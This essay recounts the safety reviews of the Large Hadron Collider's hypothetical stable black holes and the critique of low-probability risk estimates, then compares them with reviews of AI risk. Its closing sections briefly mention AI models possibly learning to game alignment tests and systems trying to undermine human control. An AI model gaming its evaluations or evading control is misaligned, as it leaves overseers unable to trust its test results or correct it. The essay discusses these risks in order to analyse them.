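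Such a hole, once trapped in the Earth, would grow in stages. At first it would be much smaller than an atom, and it could swallow a nucleus only by overcoming the electrical forces that hold the nucleus in place. When its reach exceeded the width of an atom, about 0.1 nanometres, matter would flow in like a fluid, at a rate limited by the speed of sound in the surrounding material. (Astrophysicists call this Bondi accretion.)

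The time a black hole takes to grow depends mostly on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to its ordinary, weak one. With four or more extra dimensions and no warping, the change happens within about the width of an atom, so the hole loses the benefit of strong gravity while it can still draw in matter only from a tiny distance. After some 100 billion years it would weigh around 100,000 tonnes and be absorbing mass at a rate equivalent to 300 kilowatts. But if gravity stays strong out to more than about 20 nanometres, a hole could consume the Earth before the Sun dies in about five billion years.

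| Extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Longest time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 1, warped, with the largest crossover distance allowed | about 300,000 years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 2 | tens of thousands of years | a few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 3 | 6 to 80 billion years | 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 4 or more | about 100 billion years | about 10 million years (neutron star) |

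The times for the Earth assume the fastest possible growth, and the times for stars assume the slowest. For the Earth, for example, the hole is assumed to absorb everything it captures, and the solid parts of the planet to put up no resistance. Giddings and Mangano acknowledged that the Earth times in the first two rows were too short to be reassuring, so in those cases the safety argument depends on the stars.

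### White dwarfs and neutron stars

A white dwarf is the burnt-out core of a star, with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth. If cosmic rays can make stable black holes, they must make them on white dwarfs too. To use this as evidence, Giddings and Mangano had to show that enough cosmic rays reach the star, that the star would stop the holes, and that the holes would destroy it in much less time than it has existed.

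The main obstacle was that a strong magnetic field makes cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the star's surface, which restricted the argument to white dwarfs with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss. The composition of cosmic rays was also uncertain. The energy of a heavy nucleus is divided among many protons and neutrons, so each of them hits with less. Giddings and Mangano took the extreme case, in which every cosmic ray is an iron nucleus with 56 protons and neutrons, and still found that a suitable white dwarf would trap more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years. With even more pessimistic assumptions about energy loss, it would trap more than 100 in 50 million years.

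Whether a hole stops depends on how much matter lies in its path. With two extra dimensions, the heaviest hole the LHC could make, at 14 TeV, must pass through 6.5 × 10¹⁵ grams per square centimetre to stop. A white dwarf with the mass of the Sun provides twice that along its diameter. With three extra dimensions, the same hole needs 20.2 × 10¹⁵ grams, and a white dwarf of 1.1 solar masses provides only slightly more, 21 × 10¹⁵. This narrow margin is less of a concern because, with three extra dimensions, a hole that heavy would take far longer than the Sun's lifetime to consume the Earth.

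A trapped hole would grow nearly 20,000 times faster in a white dwarf than in the Earth. Giddings and Mangano listed eight white dwarfs with suitable masses and magnetic fields, whose ages, estimated from how far they have cooled, range from about 100 million to 2.5 billion years. The oldest is a slightly doubtful example because another measurement gives it a lower mass, but WD1236-495 has 1.1 solar masses and is at least a billion years old. In the models that could threaten the Earth, trapped holes should have destroyed all eight stars within a few million years at most, and within a few thousand in the most dangerous cases. Their survival excludes stable black holes in any model where gravity stays strong beyond about 1.5 nanometres, well below the 20 nanometres at which the Earth would be in danger.

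If there are four or more extra dimensions, white dwarfs cannot stop the heaviest black holes. Neutron stars can stop them within a fraction of a millimetre, but their magnetic fields are at least 100 million gauss and keep out most of the relevant cosmic rays. Giddings and Mangano pointed out that many neutron stars have a close companion star, where cosmic rays could make neutral black holes that would then fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. They expected a typical pair to have produced enough holes over a billion years, even if only a tenth of the cosmic rays were protons. Cosmic neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not deflect, should make more. This evidence is weaker than that from white dwarfs because it depends on the composition of cosmic rays and on neutrinos that nobody had yet measured. But it is the only evidence of this kind needed for models with four or more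 extra dimensions, in which the Earth is safe anyway because the holes grow so slowly. In the models that could threaten the Earth, it supports the evidence from white dwarfs, since a trapped hole would consume a neutron star within about 50 years.

### The 2008 review and its reviewers

As the collider neared completion, CERN's management commissioned a new review from the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG). The group based its case on stable black holes on the work of Giddings and Mangano. If space and time have seven or more dimensions, such black holes would grow too slowly to matter for billions of years, and if there are five or six, they would already have made dense stars explode. The group also argued that the LHC was even less likely than RHIC to make strangelets, because its collisions are at least as hot and have a lower density of protons and neutrons.

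The title page places John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann in CERN's theory division, and Igor Tkachev at the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow, though some accounts say all five members belonged to CERN. By the title page, one member came from outside CERN, compared with five of the six in 2003. Mangano was also assessing a question on which his own paper supplied the main evidence.

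The president of CERN's governing council asked the laboratory's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of external scientists who advise the council, for an independent opinion. The committee appointed a panel of five: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Bryan Webber, Fabio Zwirner and the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft. They examined both the LSAG review and the paper by Giddings and Mangano. The *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed the conclusions and called the new argument a much stronger proof of safety than the earlier ones. LSAG had written that microscopic black holes present "no conceivable danger", but the committee acknowledged more frankly that a stable, neutral hole trapped in the Earth was conceivable, though most experts dismissed the idea, and relied on the evidence from stars to exclude the danger.

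Anonymous referees for *Physical Review D* also approved the paper before publication. Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker, who worked in Frankfurt and Darmstadt, separately analyzed the possible fates of a black hole and reached the same conclusion. All of these scientists had ties to physics, but together they provided much more scrutiny than the LSAG's membership alone would suggest.

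### Plaga's objection

The most technical challenge came in August 2008 from Rainer Plaga, a German astrophysicist. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*, Plaga (2008) accepted the calculations of Giddings and Mangano, who had considered holes that evaporate at once and holes that never do. But he said they had left out holes that radiate weakly at first and more strongly as they grow, which he studied using a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002.

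In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within a few thousandths of a second. The pressure of its radiation then limits the infall of matter, so that the hole takes in only as much mass as it radiates and its mass stays constant. It releases about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts, equivalent to 12 million tonnes of TNT every second, which would devastate the Earth. In a white dwarf, the same kind of hole would add too little heat for astronomers to notice and would take far longer than the star's age to consume it, so the survival of white dwarfs would not show that such holes are harmless to the Earth.

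Giddings and Mangano replied the same month. According to CERN, they showed that Plaga's conclusions were inconsistent and said that their original work already covered holes of this type. The hole in Plaga's example has a radius of 10⁻⁷ metres. A rough calculation with Hawking's standard formula gives a hole of that size a temperature of a few thousand degrees and a radiated power of about a millionth of a watt. Plaga's figure for the power is more than 10²² times larger, although his scenario assumes that the radiation is weaker than usual. He adapted the formula for a one-kilogram hole in ordinary four-dimensional gravity, which would be far smaller and hotter than the hole in his example.

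Casadio and Harms did not share Plaga's alarm about their model. In 2009, they and Sergio Fabi calculated how a hole would grow and decay, and argued against catastrophic growth at the LHC. Plaga responded to both replies in appendices to a later version of his paper.

Plaga's second objection does not depend on that model. Giddings and Mangano assumed that a black hole has a mass at least three times the Planck scale, because their equations are unreliable below that. Plaga pointed out that lighter holes might still form, and might interact so weakly that they pass through white dwarfs. The calculation does leave this uncertain. But a hole that could cross a white dwarf without capturing much matter would probably also have trouble consuming the Earth, which is far less dense. Giddings and Mangano had deliberately used the same gravitational interactions for white dwarfs and the Earth for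 that reason.

### Larger colliders

Later work has not overturned the conclusion for the LHC, but the conclusion does not automatically extend to more powerful colliders. The CERN Scientific Policy Committee said in its review that the evidence from white dwarfs would need further work to cover colliders of much higher energy. Peskin noted that cosmic rays become so rare with increasing energy that they provide little experience of collisions above 100 TeV.

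Physicists have since proposed a collider of that energy. A cosmic-ray proton would need about 5 × 10¹⁸ electronvolts to match its collisions, which is well within the observed range. An iron nucleus would need 56 times as much, about 3 × 10²⁰, but the highest-energy cosmic rays in the LSAG review reach only around 10²⁰. Assuming that all cosmic rays are iron, as the cautious case for the LHC did, would therefore leave almost no collisions for comparison.

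Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the safety analysis for such a machine. They recalculated how many stable black holes it would make and how many the Earth would trap, and added astrophysical sources of black holes that earlier studies had not considered. In their abstract, they report excluding electrically charged stable black holes but make no such claim for neutral ones, which were the difficult case in 2008.

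## What the episode teaches about reviewing AI risk

In October 2008, a month after CERN first sent protons round the ring, three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published *Probing the Improbable*. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far to trust any safety review that calculates a tiny chance of an enormous disaster. They did not claim to have found a mistake in CERN's physics.

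### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and experts make mistakes. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The full probability is then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The report gives only P(X|A). To get P(X), a reader must also estimate how likely the argument is to be flawed, and how likely the catastrophe would be in that case.

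If a report puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 in a billion, there may still be a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, in that case, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds 1 in 10 million, making the total risk about 100 times the stated one. Ord and colleagues used 1 in 1,000 for both unknowns, the chance of a flaw and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, and got a total of just over 1 in a million. Even a report that concludes a catastrophe is impossible shows only that the risk is zero if its argument is sound.

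"Probing the Improbable" used retractions from medical journals to estimate roughly how often scientific arguments fail. One statistical model suggested that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the best ones. Calculations in physics have failed too. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

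One strangelet analysis for RHIC took about 30 steps to reach its upper limit on the risk, 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong, more than a million times the limit. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the cosmic-ray argument for its safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit on the risk was still below 1 in a trillion a year.

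The paper itself contains the best reply to this criticism. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, arguing first from evaporation, then from electric charge, then from the survival of dense stars. How much this helps depends on how independent the arguments are. The first two rest on much the same quantum physics, so one discovery could undermine both. The evidence from stars is largely separate, although the same two people worked it out.

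Ord and colleagues still thought that the 2008 review should not be the final word. They calculated that if people were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. This is the weakest part of their case, because a mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger, and most possible mistakes would leave the Earth unharmed. A disaster would still require TeV-scale gravity, black holes that grow fast and neither evaporate nor keep their charge, and some other explanation for the survival of old white dwarfs. A figure well below 0.15 per cent seems defensible, though nobody can calculate it.

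### How much risk is acceptable

The formula gives a probability but not a threshold. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, complained that nobody seemed to have seriously examined how unlikely a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead. He drew his examples from the dispute over strangelets at RHIC. In the first version of their 1999 review for Brookhaven, four physicists wrote that an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth still left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they removed the phrase and declined to say what limit would be acceptable. They also stressed that they found the theoretical arguments against a disaster convincing on their own. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never asked the American government to reapprove the experiment based on the revised version.

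Kent converted the limits on the risk into expected deaths. The most cautious limit in the revised review, 1 in 100,000, allowed for up to 60,000 deaths, and a rival group's main limit allowed for 120. Kent noted that these were upper limits and that the true risk could have been far lower. But he calculated that the risk would have to be no higher than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year to match the standards already used for radiation hazards, even if nobody placed any value on future generations.

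Scientists had set such thresholds casually before. Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, reportedly said he would have stopped the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe had been above three in a million. When Kent asked about this figure in 2000, the physicist Hans Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

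Kent recommended agreeing in advance on how much risk is acceptable, doing the research long before the experiment, and involving experts with no stake in it. He did not want such decisions to depend on the personal standards of whichever scientists a laboratory consulted. Toby Ord later favoured an international court to consider the safety of scientific experiments, a proposal that the Washington Legal Foundation's *Can Big Government Fend Off Human Extinction* (2020) reported with scorn.

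Particle physicists readily admit that their experiments bring no financial return. Richard Posner, the judge who had doubted that RHIC was worth the risk, saw that this admission helps them, because a critic cannot show that the costs exceed a benefit that nobody has priced. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, adds that CERN's physicists also avoided putting a number on the risk. Jos Engelen, CERN's chief scientific officer, told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials had instructions to call the probability of disaster zero rather than very small. When the astronomer Martin Rees put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million, John Ellis contacted him and obtained a statement from Rees that he had never made an estimate and did not believe there was any risk.

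CERN had an understandable reason to call the risk zero, since the public easily mistakes an upper limit of one in a billion for an estimate that the world will end once in a billion tries. But zero is a value for P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound. It leaves out the part of the risk that worried Ord and colleagues, which is the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed.

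### The same conclusion for different reasons

Johnson also objected to how the case for safety had developed. Between 1999 and 2008, the main argument changed from the collider having too little energy to make black holes, to black holes evaporating, to the survival of old stars, but the verdict that the collider was safe stayed the same. He thought this pattern could be a sign of research aimed at a particular conclusion. He added that this did not make the collider dangerous.

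His account makes the changes look more abrupt than they were. He writes that CERN stopped relying on Hawking radiation after 2004, but Ellis and colleagues still expected any black holes to decay by Hawking radiation before they reached the detector walls. The 2008 review kept the old argument and added a stronger one to back it up. Scientists should fill gaps they find in their reasoning, so a changing argument is not suspicious in itself. It matters more whether the reviewers could have reached a different answer. Giddings and Mangano published scenarios in which a black hole would consume the Earth long before the Sun dies, which they would hardly have done if they had only wanted to reassure people.

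Ellis's remarks give more support to Johnson. Cartlidge (2010) writes in *Law and the end of the world*, an article for *Physics World*, that people at CERN never doubted that the LHC was safe. Ellis told the magazine that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were "a foregone conclusion", though he accepted that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate its case. He may well have been right about the physics, but a review by someone who is already sure of the answer is a poor check on it.

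### The collider in debates about AI

Few people have cited the LHC reviews in discussions of AI, and most did so in passing. The fullest discussion, Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), treats the episode as a false alarm. Omaar, an analyst at a technology policy think tank, compared fears of "God-like AI" with fears that the LHC would make a black hole, and cited the paper by Giddings and Thomas as a case of experts who "indulged the fantasy". She argued that halting physics research to avoid a speculative disaster would have been misguided. But she also told the senators that the absence of a catastrophe was no reason to ignore potential risks or do without oversight, and that they could not know which AI experts were right.

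Omaar misreads the 2001 paper, which predicted black holes without suggesting that they were dangerous. Omaar also overlooks that almost all the specialists rejected the fears about the LHC, while some of the best-known AI specialists share the fears about AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25 per cent, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Hinton called such numbers "a wild guess". They may be far too high, but an outsider who trusted the experts about the collider has no similar reason to dismiss the warnings about AI.

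Leben opens *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager*, an essay for *Philosophy Now*, with the LHC to ask how probable human extinction must be before it outweighs the benefits of a technology. Leben says that no physicist declared a disaster utterly impossible, which is hard to reconcile with Engelen's instructions to say "zero". In his 2009 study of the LHC case, Johnson named "artificially intelligent machines" among the threats that might next lead to a doomsday lawsuit, and he meant his methods for judging experts to apply to such cases too. In a law thesis that moves from the LHC controversy to existential risks in general, Arvidsson (2023) developed a similar approach, looking for weaknesses in the people and organisations that assess a risk and in the information they use.

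No prominent researcher, company or official appears to have recommended CERN's reviews as a model for AI, although the 2008 review was much like the safety cases that leading AI developers now refer to in their safety policies. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) defines a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper takes its methods from safety engineering rather than particle physics.

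Even writers who look to history for lessons about AI tend to choose other cases. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be before people take it seriously, and uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as his example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) lists a century of failed predictions of doom about chemical weapons, nuclear war and terrorism, but does not mention colliders.

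### What CERN had that AI developers lack

None of these writers compares the two kinds of review point by point. Anyone who does will find that CERN's reviewers had several advantages.

Physicists assessing the collider's safety could rely on well-tested theory. Nobody knew how gravity behaves at 1 TeV, but they did know how charged particles slow down in rock, how matter flows and how white dwarfs cool. That was enough to work out what would happen in the worst case. By contrast, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish the results of alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them, a problem that does not arise with black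 holes.

Cosmic rays had also produced collisions like the LHC's many times over, but there is no such natural record for advanced AI. Ord and colleagues suggested testing an estimate of a rare catastrophe against the smaller, more common accidents that the same theory predicts. AI systems have had many small failures that could be used for such a test, whereas there were no small black-hole accidents to count. After what Cotra describes as a recent wave of misalignment incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

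The LHC had one operator and could do no harm before its beams collided, so CERN could finish a review before then and, in principle, act on it. Many companies in several countries develop AI, so a review that stops one does not stop the others. AI systems also aren't switched on at a single moment. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who study AI policy, told Gioino (2026), in *We can't trust them completely*, that companies have often run models internally without deploying safeguards. A review required only before public release would come too late to prevent problems that arise during internal use.

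These differences change how the formula applies. If the stated risk is already 10 per cent, a small chance of error in the argument makes almost no difference to the total, so the correction barely changes Hinton's or Amodei's figures. It matters when a company says that a particular model is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a safety case puts the risk of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000. Because the science is so young, the argument might have a 1 in 10 chance of being flawed, and the risk if it is flawed might be 1 in 100. The total is then about 1 in 900, eleven times the stated risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) deals with the same problem. Safety cases usually make yes-or-no claims, such as that a system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, and the paper asks how a decision-maker can attach a probability to such a claim. Using several independent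 arguments should help here, as it did at CERN, but tests are not independent if a model can game them in the same way.

CERN commissioned the 2008 review itself, and its council had outside scientists check the result. Cotra says there has been much discussion of giving third parties a similar role in AI. They might evaluate companies' safety cases, audit whether companies follow their own safety policies, and verify any commitments to slow development. An outside auditor is more independent than an employee, but one hired by the company would still have an interest in keeping it as a client.

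Cotra considers these roles valuable but worries that talk of auditing is premature, because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or refute. Kent's advice to agree on limits in advance has the same problem, since a limit is of little use when nobody can measure the risk. The LHC's reviewers did make claims that an outsider could check. Giddings and Mangano published their equations, their assumptions and a list of eight stars, and within two months Rainer Plaga, whom CERN had not asked for a review, was trying to prove them wrong.
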